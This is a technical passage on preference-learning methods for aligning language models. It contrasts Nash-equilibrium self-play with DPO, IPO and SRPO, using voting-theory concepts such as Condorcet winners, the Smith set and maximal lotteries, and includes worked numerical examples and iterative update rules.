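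Restricting the available policies can create a cycle between them even when the responses have a clear order. Munos and colleagues borrow an example from a puzzle about dice. The responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and the higher number always wins. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and another from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The average number is 5 for each policy, so a developer choosing only among these three by average score, with the numbers as scores, would see no difference between them.

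### Majority winners and the Smith set

The argument from voting theory is that the equilibrium policy always chooses a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other by majority vote, if one exists. Reward maximisation may not. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) consider five people ranking colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the first choice of a majority and therefore a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always gives blue. But red wins 7 of the 15 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest fitted reward. If green, which nobody ranks first, is removed, blue has the higher reward and reward maximisation switches from red to blue.

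The equilibrium does not have this particular problem. If we remove a response that the equilibrium policy never gives, the policy is still an equilibrium, because it still wins at least half its comparisons against every remaining response.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested these predictions by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. Reward-based training led the model to answer red almost every time when green was an option and blue when it was not. The self-play algorithm of Swamy and colleagues led it to answer blue in both cases. When the simulated preferences formed a symmetric cycle, self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while reward-based training settled on green, although green was no more preferred overall than the other colours. The experiment used one-word answers and known preferences, so it checks that the algorithms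 reach their predicted targets but gives little evidence about open-ended text.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee that holds even when there is no Condorcet winner. If no two responses tie, an equilibrium policy never gives a response from outside the Smith set, which is the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group in more than half of comparisons. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. In example A, it contains all three responses.

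An equilibrium policy never gives a response from outside the Smith set, because another policy could then beat it, and no policy can beat an equilibrium. If the policy gave only outside responses, any member of the Smith set would beat it. If it gave both kinds, an opponent could copy it, drop the outside responses and scale up the probabilities of the rest. The copy would win half the time when the original gave a response from the Smith set and more than half the time when it gave an outside response, so it would beat the original overall.

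The equilibrium policy doesn't always use the whole Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, so all four are in the set. Responses 1, 2 and 3 also form a cycle, with every contest won by two to one. The equilibrium policy gives each of these three a third of the time and never gives response 4, which beats only response 1. Even when some responses form a cycle, the policy doesn't mix if another response beats all the others. It always gives that response.

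A developer can get some of these benefits without a game. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair. If every pair is equally common, the fitted rewards then rank responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. This rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, and if there are no ties, its top response always belongs to the Smith set. In the colour example, recording only the majority's choice would be enough to change the answer from red to blue.

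Cycles remain a problem for the Copeland rule. Swamy and colleagues give an example with four options, where three form a cycle and two tie for the highest Copeland score. Noise in the data would determine which of the two gets the higher reward, whereas the equilibrium gives each option in the cycle a probability of one third.

### Copies of a response

A developer who samples candidate responses from a language model may collect several wordings of one answer and only one of another. These duplicates can change which response gets the highest learned reward. In example A, suppose the data contain four wordings of response 1 that judges treat as identical, and all six responses are equally common. The average win rate of response 1 is now 0.53 and that of response 3 is 0.55, so response 3 has the highest reward. The judges' preferences haven't changed, but response 1 makes up more of mu,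 and response 3 does well against it.

Adding exact copies of a response does not change the equilibrium probabilities of the other responses. Response 3 still has a probability of 0.6 and response 2 a probability of 0.2, and the four wordings of response 1 share the remaining 0.2 in any proportion.

Halpern and colleagues note, however, that adding a near-copy of a response can change the equilibrium, however close the resemblance. Suppose response a beats response b in 50.1 per cent of comparisons, and the developer adds a slightly improved wording of b that beats both a and b by the same narrow margin. The equilibrium moves all its probability from a to the new wording. The effect is so large because a and b were almost tied, but judges may well be almost evenly divided on contested questions.

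Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted version of the Bradley–Terry loss, due to Procaccia and colleagues, that helps reward learning handle near-copies. It gives less weight to responses that have many others similar to them. Adding a close enough copy then hardly changes the rewards, as long as preferences vary smoothly between similar responses. The developer must choose how to measure similarity, and the result depends on that choice. The equilibrium needs no such measure, but it protects only against exact copies.

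### Axioms that single out the equilibrium

The arguments so far compare the equilibrium with reward maximisation, and some other rule might do better than both. The equilibrium policies of the unpenalised game are known in voting theory as maximal lotteries. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove that the rule that selects them is the only randomised voting rule with both of the following properties.

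- **Population-consistency:** if two separate groups of voters would each accept a lottery, the combined group must accept it too.
- **Composition-consistency:** if every voter ranks some options next to each other, the rule can treat them as variants of one option. It decides how much probability the variants get together, then divides this as if only the variants were available.

For example, suppose two variants together get half the probability, and the rule would choose between them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 if they were the only options. They then get 1/3 and 1/6. Composition-consistency thus covers exact copies and also determines how similar but distinguishable options share their probability. Population-consistency matters to developers who combine datasets, as Swamy and colleagues point out, because merging two datasets that lead to the same policy should not change that policy.

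The theorem also assumes some weaker conditions. Replacing each voter with several identical voters must not change the result, and with one voter and two options, the rule must not always choose the option the voter likes less. Both main properties are necessary. For example, a rule that picks a random voter and follows their first choice is population-consistent but not composition-consistent. Brandl and Brandt also prove that no rule without randomisation can combine population-consistency with even the weaker requirement that copies of one option never affect the probability of the others, which gives a reason to randomise that doesn't depend on imagining an opponent.

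The theorem supports the equilibrium only to the extent that one accepts its axioms. These do not include monotonicity, which DPO has and the unpenalised equilibrium lacks. The theorem concerns voters who rank all the options, and it does not cover the regularised equilibrium.

### Changing what the players win

The players could compete for something other than the probability of winning. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the payoff P(y beats y') with f(P(y beats y')) for some function f and ask which functions preserve the properties above. They assume that no two responses tie and, for the second and third results, that f is continuous at 1/2.

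| Property of the first player's equilibrium policy | Condition on f |
|---|---|
| Always gives a Condorcet winner if there is one | f(t) < f(1/2) for t below 1/2, and f(t) ≥ f(1/2) for t above 1/2 |
| Also mixes whenever there is no Condorcet winner | f(t) < f(1/2) for t below 1/2, and f(t) + f(1 − t) ≥ 2f(1/2) for all t |
| Never leaves the Smith set | f(t) < f(1/2) for t below 1/2, and f(t) + f(1 − t) = 2f(1/2) for all t |

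Each condition is necessary and sufficient. The equality in the last row makes the game symmetric, so both players face the same problem. None of the conditions requires f to be increasing.

The results also apply to errors in a trained preference model, because these errors unintentionally change the payoff. If the model gets the direction of every majority right and assigns a probability of one half to a response compared with itself, the equilibrium still selects a Condorcet winner, however inaccurate the model is about the size of the majorities. For the equilibrium to stay in the Smith set, the probabilities the model assigns to each response in a pair winning must also sum to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several models in use, including that of Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee this.

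The log-odds, log( P / (1 − P) ), satisfy all three conditions. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, they equal the difference between two scores, so the opponent's choice doesn't affect the best policy and the game reduces to ordinary reward maximisation. So when DPO misses a Condorcet winner, the cause is its averaging over a fixed mu, not its use of log-odds. In the game, the opponent can choose any response.

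Different payoffs can still lead to quite different mixtures. In example A the equilibrium policies are:

| Payoff | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Log-odds of winning | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Direction of the majority only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cube of the margin | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

All four payoffs have the Condorcet and Smith properties, so these properties can't be used to choose between them. The third payoff isn't continuous at 1/2, but Shi and colleagues prove the result for it separately. Population-consistency can help narrow the choice, since Brandl and Brandt give the cube of the margin as an example of a rule that has composition-consistency but not population-consistency. Having both properties requires the plain probability of winning, or a payoff that leads to the same policies. However, no smooth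 payoff can make the equilibrium match a chosen target policy in general, such as one that reproduces the proportions in which people favour each response.

### What the KL penalty changes

Developers train with a penalty, so they aim for the regularised equilibrium, which always exists. A player's win probability is linear in that player's own policy, and subtracting tau times the KL divergence makes the payoff concave in that policy. For the same reason, the payoff is convex in the opponent's policy. Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 extends von Neumann's result to such games.

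The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. Its strict curvature leaves only one best reply to any fixed opponent. Suppose p and q are both equilibrium policies. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium policies are interchangeable, so p played against q is also an equilibrium. Then p and q are both best replies to q, and since q has only one best reply, they must be the same policy.

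The cost is a weaker guarantee. At the regularised equilibrium pi\*, no rival can gain in the penalised game, which means that for every policy pi'

P(pi\* beats pi') ≥ 1/2 + tau × KL(pi\*, reference) − tau × KL(pi', reference).

The equilibrium policy still wins at least half its comparisons against any rival that is no further from the reference policy than it is. It can lose to a rival that is further away, but its win rate falls below half by at most tau times the difference between the two policies' divergences from the reference. In example A, with tau = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, this bound guarantees a win rate of at least about 40 per cent against an opponent who always gives response 3, and the actual win rate is 48 per cent.

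For language models, the guarantee can be empty. If the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response an average log-probability of −1, the whole response has a log-probability of −100, so a policy that always gives this response has a divergence of 100. With tau = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, the penalty on that policy is 0.8. Under the formula, the regularised equilibrium could then lose every comparison against it. The guarantee is stronger against rivals that spread their probability over many plausible responses, because their divergence is much smaller.

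The Condorcet, Smith and copy results above likewise apply to the game without a penalty. If one of two responses wins 60 per cent of comparisons, the unpenalised equilibrium always chooses it, but with tau = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the penalised equilibrium chooses it with a probability of only 0.73. As tau shrinks, these properties return, but so does the sensitivity to near ties. The penalty thus makes the equilibrium more stable and keeps it closer to a known model, but weakens the claim that it beats all rivals.

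### Is a worst-case opponent too pessimistic?

No user replies to a language model with the response most likely to beat it, so a developer may reasonably ask why training should allow for such an opponent. Allowing for one can lower the win rate against other opponents. In example A, always giving response 1 wins 57 per cent of comparisons against an opponent who picks uniformly at random, while the equilibrium policy wins exactly half. If a developer knows which rival matters, such as the model now in use, the best reply to that rival is a better target. IPO trains towards this reply, subject to the KL penalty, when mu is the rival's distribution.

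But methods that fit a reward also depend on an opponent, mu, which often reflects how someone collected the data more than any rival the model will face. Munos and colleagues point out that the best reply to mu can itself be easy to beat. The equilibrium removes the need to choose an opponent.

The opponent in the game is also less powerful than the term "worst case" might suggest. It can only choose responses from the same set as the policy, and it does not control the prompts or the judges. It can at best tie with an unpenalised equilibrium policy. That policy does not always spread its probability across several responses either, since it puts all of it on a Condorcet winner when there is one.

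The guarantee is perhaps easiest to understand as a test of stability, in that no proposed replacement would beat the current policy more than half the time. This is useful when nobody knows in advance what the alternatives will be.

The equilibrium policy protects against bad comparisons, but it doesn't protect individual people. Swamy and colleagues suggest that randomising avoids making a significant part of the population consistently unhappy. That is plausible for the cycle in their example, where the policy chooses each option some of the time. But when 51 per cent of judges always prefer one of two responses and 49 per cent always prefer the other, the equilibrium policy never gives the second group the response they prefer.

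## Why one loss on fixed data cannot return the equilibrium

In example A, DPO and IPO both favour response 1, while the equilibrium policy gives response 3 three fifths of the time. More comparisons would not close this gap, because the DPO and IPO policies are already calculated for unlimited data. Changing tau would not close it either. Nor would changing the loss, if the new loss still averages over comparisons from a fixed sampling distribution and only the policy is trained.

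### What the two losses take from the preferences

Suppose the two responses in each comparison come independently from mu, and mu gives every response some probability. Write w(y) for the average win rate of y:

w(y) = sum over y' of mu(y') × P(y beats y').

As before, s(y) = tau × log( pi(y) / reference(y) ) is the implicit reward. At the minimum of a loss, a tiny change in any single s(y) leaves the average loss unchanged. If we raise s(y) slightly, the DPO loss on comparisons between y and y' changes at the rate

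1 / (1 + exp(−(s(y) − s(y')))) − P(y beats y'),

which is the predicted probability that y wins minus the true one. Weighting this by mu(y'), adding up over y' and setting the total to zero gives DPO's first-order condition, which is the equation for the fitted scores given earlier:

sum over y' of mu(y') / (1 + exp(−(s(y) − s(y')))) = w(y).

The same steps for IPO's squared loss give

sum over y' of mu(y') × (1/2 + s(y) − s(y')) = w(y).

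The two conditions differ only in the function that converts a difference in implicit reward into a predicted probability, which is the logistic curve for DPO and a straight line for IPO. In both, the preference function appears only on the right-hand side, as w(y). Under IPO's condition, s(y) equals w(y) plus a constant, which is the closed form given earlier.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) derives both conditions and proves that each loss has a single minimiser. For DPO, this holds only if no group of responses wins every comparison against the rest, since the scores would otherwise grow without limit. Holliday and colleagues trace this requirement to a theorem that Ford proved in 1957, and find that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of responses in CoVal meet it. With unlimited data, the requirement is met whenever every P(y beats y') lies strictly between 0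 and 1.

So two preference functions with the same average win rates lead to the same policy. Averaging loses a lot of information. Four responses have six pairwise probabilities but only three independent win rates, because the mu-weighted average of w is always one half. A hundred responses have 4,950 probabilities but only 99 independent win rates.

Common variations don't recover the information. Developers often add a penalty on large scores when they fit a reward model. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that each response's observed win rate then equals its predicted win rate plus a multiple of its score, so the fit still depends on the preferences only through the observed win rates. If the pairs aren't drawn independently from mu, the fit depends on each response's total number of wins instead of w(y).

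*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes DPO's minimiser in terms of the distributions of winning and losing responses. DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the winners than among the losers. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from mu, a response y with win rate w(y) against mu makes up 2 × mu(y) × w(y) of the winners and 2 × mu(y) × (1 − w(y)) of the losers. These distributions therefore also depend on the preferences only through the win rates.

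### Two preference functions that the losses cannot tell apart

Example B has three responses with

P(1 beats 2) = 0.65, P(1 beats 3) = 0.55, P(3 beats 2) = 0.55.

Response 1 beats both others, so it is a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium policy always gives it. Example B is example A with 0.15 subtracted from the probabilities that 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. Each response then does 0.15 worse in one contest and 0.15 better in the other, so under uniform mu the average win rates are 0.567, 0.433 and 0.5 in both examples.

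DPO and IPO therefore each return the same policy for both examples. But the equilibrium policies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (1, 0, 0), so neither method can return the equilibrium in both. The table gives IPO's policy for several values of tau with a uniform reference policy, along with its duality gap in each example.

| tau | IPO policy | Duality gap in A | Duality gap in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.36, 0.31, 0.33) | 0.12 | 0.13 |
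| 0.15 | (0.49, 0.20, 0.31) | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | (0.75, 0.05, 0.20) | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | (1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | 0.20 | 0.00 |

In example B a smaller tau is always better. In example A the gap is smallest near tau = 0.15, where it is still 0.06. DPO does no better than IPO here, because it gives exactly the same policies when its tau is about four times as large.

Aiming for the regularised equilibrium doesn't help. With tau = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, this equilibrium is about (0.39, 0.17, 0.44) in example A and (0.55, 0.14, 0.31) in example B, while IPO returns (0.56, 0.15, 0.29) in both. IPO is close to the equilibrium in B, but the data it uses could equally have come from A.

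The same problem arises when sampling is not uniform. For any mu, we can change the probabilities that 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 by amounts proportional to mu(3), mu(1) and mu(2), respectively, without changing any average win rate. A large enough change can turn a Condorcet winner into one member of a cycle.

Sampling from the equilibrium policy does not guarantee that either loss will return it. If the equilibrium policy gives every response some probability, as in example A, then every response wins exactly half its comparisons against that policy. Because the win rates are all equal, both losses return the reference policy, whether or not it is the equilibrium. With mu = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and a uniform reference policy, training leaves the model unchanged, with a duality gap of 0.13.

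### What a better sampling distribution can repair

A less demanding aim is for the loss to rank the responses correctly. Chen and colleagues show that IPO with a uniform reference policy can fail at this too. For every fixed mu, they construct preferences under which the Condorcet winner doesn't get the highest probability. In their construction for uniform mu, response 1 beats each of the other two in 58 per cent of comparisons, while response 2 beats response 3 in 92 per cent. Response 2 beats response 3 so often that its average win rate is 0.61, compared with 0.56 for response 1, so IPO gives response 2 a higher probability even though it loses to response 1 more often than not.

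Chen and colleagues also prove that for any preferences with a Condorcet winner, the winner ranks first under some mu. If nearly all the samples are the Condorcet winner, its win rate is about one half, and every other response wins less than half. When there is no Condorcet winner, some mu still ranks every member of the Smith set above every response outside it. One such mu is the equilibrium of the game with all preferences reversed, restricted to the Smith set. Every member wins at least half its comparisons against this mixture, and every outsider wins less than half. Adding a small amount of uniform sampling then covers all the responses.

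This result is stronger than the equilibrium's in one respect, because an unpenalised equilibrium policy can give some members of the Smith set zero probability. But the developer needs to know a good deal about P to choose such a mu, and a developer who already knew the Condorcet winner would have little need of the loss. Chen and colleagues suggest using an estimate from earlier comparisons, but leave the method to future work.

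A developer who fully knows P can even choose mu so that IPO returns a mixed equilibrium. In example A, take a uniform reference policy, tau = 0.05 and mu = (0.31, 0.09, 0.60). Responses 1 and 2 then each have a win rate of 0.467, and response 3 has 0.522. The difference of 0.055 makes response 3 about three times as likely as each of the others, since exp(0.055 / 0.05) is about 3, and the resulting policy is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). So the limit applies when mu is chosen without knowledge of the preferences. A suitable mu may exist for a particular P, but finding it is at least as hard as finding the equilibrium.

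Getting the whole order right can be impossible for any mu, even if the preferences contain no cycle. Chen and colleagues prove this with an example of four responses. The following numbers have the same effect:

| | Beats 2 | Beats 3 | Beats 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Response 2 | | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Response 3 | | | 0.60 |

The majority order is 1, 2, 3, 4. Response 1's win rate is at least as high as response 2's only if responses 1 and 2 together make up at least half of mu. Response 3's win rate is at least as high as response 4's only if responses 3 and 4 together make up at least 60 per cent. No distribution meets both requirements. In other examples, the best response can rank anywhere except last, depending on mu.

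The problem does not arise if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that whenever i ranks above j and j above k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, and so against any mixture of opponents. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property, and so does example B. IPO ranks response 1 first in example B under every mu, but a developer who sees only the win rates can't tell that the preferences are those of example B.

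Mu still affects how strongly IPO favours the better responses. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds, responses 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 1, 0 and −5, and tau is 0.1. With uniform mu and a uniform reference policy, IPO makes response 1 about 4.7 times as likely as response 2. If response 3 makes up a tenth of mu and the other two share the rest equally, the ratio rises to 8.0. Responses 1 and 2 both beat response 3 almost every time, so comparisons with it hardly separate them. Chen and colleagues prove that sampling more from the top of the ranking widens such gaps under certain conditions, for example when there are a few good responses and a long tail of bad ones.

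Chen and colleagues state the ranking results only for IPO, but all of them carry over to DPO because it orders responses by the same win rates. They also prove that DPO's minimiser depends on mu unless the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, which is consistent with the earlier result for reward models.

They also give a weaker result on concentration for DPO. When the model fails, making mu slightly more uniform reduces a weighted average of the gaps between scores, up to an error that is small when the gaps are large.

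### Other losses

The argument works because, for both the logistic and squared losses, swapping the winner and loser of a pair changes the loss by an amount proportional to the difference in their implicit rewards. Averaged over all pairs, these changes give a sum of the scores weighted by mu(y) × (w(y) − 1/2), and P affects the loss only through this sum.

Most other losses lack this property. Tang and colleagues list several, including the hinge loss, which is zero once the winner leads by at least 1, and the exponential loss, exp(−(s(winner) − s(loser))). They note that a formula for the fitted rewards is known only in a few cases, such as the squared loss, and the logistic loss when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The hinge loss still depends only on the win rates as long as no lead exceeds 1. The exponential loss uses more information, but this makes little difference in our examples.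 With uniform mu, it puts response 1 ahead of response 2 by 0.278 in example A and 0.272 in example B, and ranks response 1 first in both.

A more general argument rules out all such losses. Suppose a loss assigns each comparison a number that depends on the policy, the winner and the loser, and averages these numbers over pairs from a fixed distribution. The average loss is then linear in the preference function P, so averaging two preference functions also averages their losses.

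Now take example A and its reverse, in which response 2 beats 1 with probability 0.8, 3 beats 2 with probability 0.6 and 1 beats 3 with probability 0.6. Both have the equilibrium policy (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), because every response ties with that policy in example A and still ties with it when the preferences are reversed. If the loss worked, this policy would be the only minimiser in both cases, and so the only minimiser of the average of the two losses. That average is the loss for the averaged preferences, in which every comparison is a coin toss, so (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) would be the only minimiser of the coin-toss loss.

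The same reasoning applies to a symmetric cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 0.6. The equilibrium policy for both this cycle and its reverse gives each response a third of the time, and the two preference functions again average to coin tosses. So (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would also have to be the only minimiser of the coin-toss loss, which contradicts the previous case. Therefore no loss of this kind can have the equilibrium as its only minimiser for every preference function with a unique equilibrium.

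This argument applies only to the game without a KL penalty. With the penalty, a cycle and its reverse generally have different equilibria, so the contradiction no longer follows. Examples A and B show that DPO and IPO also fail to return the equilibrium of the penalised game, but whether other losses can return it remains open here.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a different limit for a broad family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and the losses of Tang and colleagues. If the reference policy already reflects people's preferences perfectly on some prompts and poorly on others, then under mild assumptions any loss in the family that improves the policy where it is poor also makes it worse where it was perfect. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) restates the result and explains why it holds for DPO and IPO. Every log-ratio in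 the loss is zero at the reference policy, and moving the policy away from that point can almost always lower the loss.

Their standard of a perfect policy is one whose probabilities match the proportions of people who prefer each response, rather than the equilibrium. If 80 per cent of judges prefer response 1 to response 2, that policy is (0.8, 0.2). When it is both mu and the reference policy, IPO with tau = 0.1 raises the probability of response 1 to about 0.99. If mu is the reference policy and gives every response some probability, DPO and IPO leave it unchanged only when every response has a win rate of one half against it, in which case it is already an equilibrium of the unpenalised game.

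### The duality gap as a loss, and fitting the preferences first

The equilibrium does minimise one convex loss, namely the duality gap:

gap(pi) = 2 × (max over y' of P(y' beats pi)) − 1.

For a fixed y', P(y' beats pi) is linear in the probabilities of pi, so the gap, as a maximum of linear functions, is convex in pi. The gap is not an average over comparisons, so the argument above does not apply to it. The y' that attains the maximum depends on both pi and P, so averaging two preference functions doesn't average their gaps. For example, the uniform policy has a gap of 0.13 in example A and in its reverse, but a gap of zero under their average, where every comparison is a coin toss.

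With three responses, we can find the maximum by checking each opponent. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so a training method has to search for a strong opponent, and search again whenever the policy changes. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) gives this as a reason learning an equilibrium is much harder than maximising a reward.

Another way round the limit is to fit a preference model to the fixed data, then solve the game that the model defines. With unlimited data, a preference model trained with an ordinary logistic loss recovers P whatever mu is, provided every pair appears. For a short list of responses, the game can be solved with a linear programme that chooses the probabilities of pi to maximise v, subject to P(pi beats y') ≥ v for every y'. At the solution, v is one half. This method gives the right policy in both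 examples A and B.

The comparisons contain enough information to find the equilibrium, but DPO and IPO discard it by reducing the preferences to one number per response. Munos and colleagues first learn a preference model from the comparisons. Their algorithms then generate new responses and use the model to judge them, instead of minimising a loss on stored comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the analysis by Munos and colleagues assumes the preference model is known, whereas Ye and colleagues also study how to learn it from stored data when the true model belongs to a known finite set.

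### An offline loss for a different game

Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, solve a min-max problem with a loss on stored comparisons, and their solution doesn't depend on mu. Their method, SRPO, trains two policies. One writes a response y, and a revision policy, rho, reads y and writes a better response y'. The objective is

min over pi of max over rho of [ average over y from pi of ( P(rho(· | y) beats y) − tau × KL(rho(· | y), reference(· | y)) ) + tau × KL(pi, reference) ].

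The revision policy tries to beat each response it sees, and the first policy tries to write responses that leave little room for improvement.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the Nash game as simultaneous, meaning that both players choose at the same time. In SRPO, by contrast, the second player sees the response that the first policy drew, so mixing no longer protects the first player.

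The difference is visible in the formulas. If the revision policy's reference distribution ignores y, the second player's best penalised payoff in each problem, leaving out the charge on pi, is

- in the Nash game: tau × log( sum over y' of reference(y') × exp( P(y' beats pi) / tau ) )
- in SRPO: the average over y from pi of tau × log( sum over y' of reference(y') × exp( P(y' beats y) / tau ) )

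In the Nash game, the opponent replies to the policy's average behaviour. In SRPO, the opponent replies to each response separately, so its payoff is never lower than in the Nash game.

SRPO also has an explicit solution. The best revision policy gives y' a probability proportional to reference(y' | y) × exp( P(y' beats y) / tau ). If Z(y) is the sum of these terms over all y', the first policy is proportional to reference(y) / Z(y). A response is therefore likely if few others beat it with high probability.

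In example A with tau = 0.1 and uniform reference policies, this gives about (0.48, 0.08, 0.44), compared with (0.39, 0.17, 0.44) for the regularised equilibrium. As tau shrinks, the SRPO policy comes to depend only on each response's highest loss rate against any one rival. That rate is at most 60 per cent for responses 1 and 3, but response 2 loses 80 per cent of comparisons to response 1, so the policy approaches (0.5, 0, 0.5). An opponent who always gives response 3 beats that policy 55 per cent of the time. In example B, SRPO approaches the equilibrium because there is a Condorcet winner, which no other response beats.

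SRPO can distinguish examples A and B from fixed data because it also trains a revision policy. This policy has a separate distribution for every response it might be given as input, so it can store the whole preference function. The general argument against losses on fixed data covered only losses that train the policy and nothing else, so it doesn't apply to SRPO.

To obtain the loss, Choi and colleagues combine the two solutions into an equation for P. Write a(y) for log( pi(y) / reference(y) ) and a(y' | y) for the same log-ratio of the revision policy. Then

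P(y' beats y) = 1/2 + (tau / 2) × [ a(y' | y) + a(y') − a(y | y') − a(y) ].

One part of the loss is the squared error in this equation, and the other is the squared error in a similar equation that involves only the revision policy. Choi and colleagues state that any weighting of the two parts leads to the solution, but both must have some weight. The first part alone can be zero for any policy that gives every response some probability, if the revision policy adjusts to match. The second part doesn't involve the first policy.

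Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparisons among three responses, one of them a Condorcet winner. DPO, IPO and SRPO all favoured the winner when mu was uniform. When the weakest response made up 70 per cent of the samples, DPO and IPO switched to a response that beats the weakest one 99 per cent of the time, while SRPO's policy barely changed. The theory predicts this, but the simulation gave no weight to the part of the loss that fits only the revision policy, so SRPO's result may also depend on where training started.

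They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. After the model had revised its summaries five times, GPT-4 preferred them to human-written ones about 90 per cent of the time, 15 percentage points more often than it preferred DPO's, which did not improve with revision. The experiment supports training a model to revise its answers, but it changed the task rather than mu alone, so it is only indirect evidence that the method is robust to changes in the sampling distribution.

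## Reaching the equilibrium with a sequence of losses

The argument against fixed-data losses assumes that the developer fixes mu before training. Developers can avoid this limitation by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. In each round, the current policy generates responses, judges compare them, and training minimises a loss on those comparisons. The next round starts from the resulting policy. Each loss still captures only average win rates, but each round measures them against a different policy, so the rounds together provide information that a single set of win rates lacks.

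### The update in one round

Let pi_t be the policy at the start of round t, and let w_t(y) be P(y beats pi_t), the chance that response y beats a response drawn from that policy. Switching to the best reply to pi_t each round never settles in example A, because the best replies cycle from response 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that jumping to the best reply is unstable even when the reply includes the KL penalty.

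The remedy is to charge the policy for leaving pi_t as well as for leaving the reference policy. The next policy is the pi that maximises

P(pi beats pi_t) − tau × KL(pi, reference) − (1/eta − tau) × KL(pi, pi_t).

Here eta is the step size, which can be at most 1/tau. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy always has weight tau, while the penalty for moving away from pi_t grows as eta shrinks, so a small eta keeps the next policy close to pi_t. At eta = 1/tau the penalty for moving away from pi_t is zero, and the next policy is the best response to pi_t, subject only to the reference penalty.

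Since P(pi beats pi_t) is the average of w_t(y) over responses drawn from pi, this is the penalised reward maximisation behind DPO, with w_t as the reward and two policies to stay near instead of one. The same algebra gives the solution:

pi_{t+1}(y) is proportional to pi_t(y)^(1 − eta × tau) × reference(y)^(eta × tau) × exp( eta × w_t(y) ).

The first two factors pull the current policy slightly back towards the reference. The last factor gives more weight to responses that often beat the current policy. With tau = 0 the update is pi_t(y) × exp( eta × w_t(y) ), known as exponential weights or Hedge, which Freund and Schapire used in 1999 to solve two-player games.

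### Turning the update into a regression

As with DPO, the normalising constant disappears when we compare two responses. For a candidate policy pi, let

h_t(y, y') = log( pi(y) / pi(y') ) − (1 − eta × tau) × log( pi_t(y) / pi_t(y') ) − eta × tau × log( reference(y) / reference(y') ).

If pi is the next policy, then h_t(y, y') = eta × (w_t(y) − w_t(y')) for every pair. So training can minimise

average over y and y' of ( h_t(y, y') − eta × (w_t(y) − w_t(y')) )²,

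which is zero at the next policy and, if the pairs cover all the responses, nowhere else. During the round pi_t and the reference policy stay fixed, and a language model can easily compute the probability of any particular response.

The win rates are harder to obtain, since each one takes comparisons with many draws from pi_t. Zhang and colleagues remove them too. They draw both responses from pi_t, ask for one judgement, and minimise

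average of ( h_t(winner, loser) − eta / 2 )².

The two losses provably differ only by a constant that does not depend on pi. This is because each response is compared with another draw from pi_t, so its wins and losses average out to its win rate against pi_t. If the pairs came from another policy, the average would be the win rate against that policy.

Example A illustrates the averaging with a uniform current policy, eta = 1 and tau = 0. Response 1 beats response 2 in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the average target for h(1, 2) is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. The average targets for h(2, 3) and h(3, 1) are both 0.1. No policy can meet all three targets, because the log-ratios around a cycle add up to zero and these targets add up to 0.5. The least-squares fit is 0.133, −0.067 and −0.067, which are exactly the differences between the win rates of responses 1, 2 and 3 (0.567, 0.433 and 0.5).

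When tau = 0, each round is IPO with pi_t as both the sampling distribution and the reference policy, and 1/eta as the penalty weight.

### Two rounds on example A

Starting from the uniform policy with eta = 1 and tau = 0, two rounds of the exact update give:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Win rate against it | 0.567 | 0.433 | 0.500 |
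| Policy after round 1 | 0.356 | 0.311 | 0.333 |
| Win rate against it | 0.560 | 0.427 | 0.504 |
| Policy after round 2 | 0.377 | 0.289 | 0.334 |
| Win rate against it | 0.553 | 0.420 | 0.509 |

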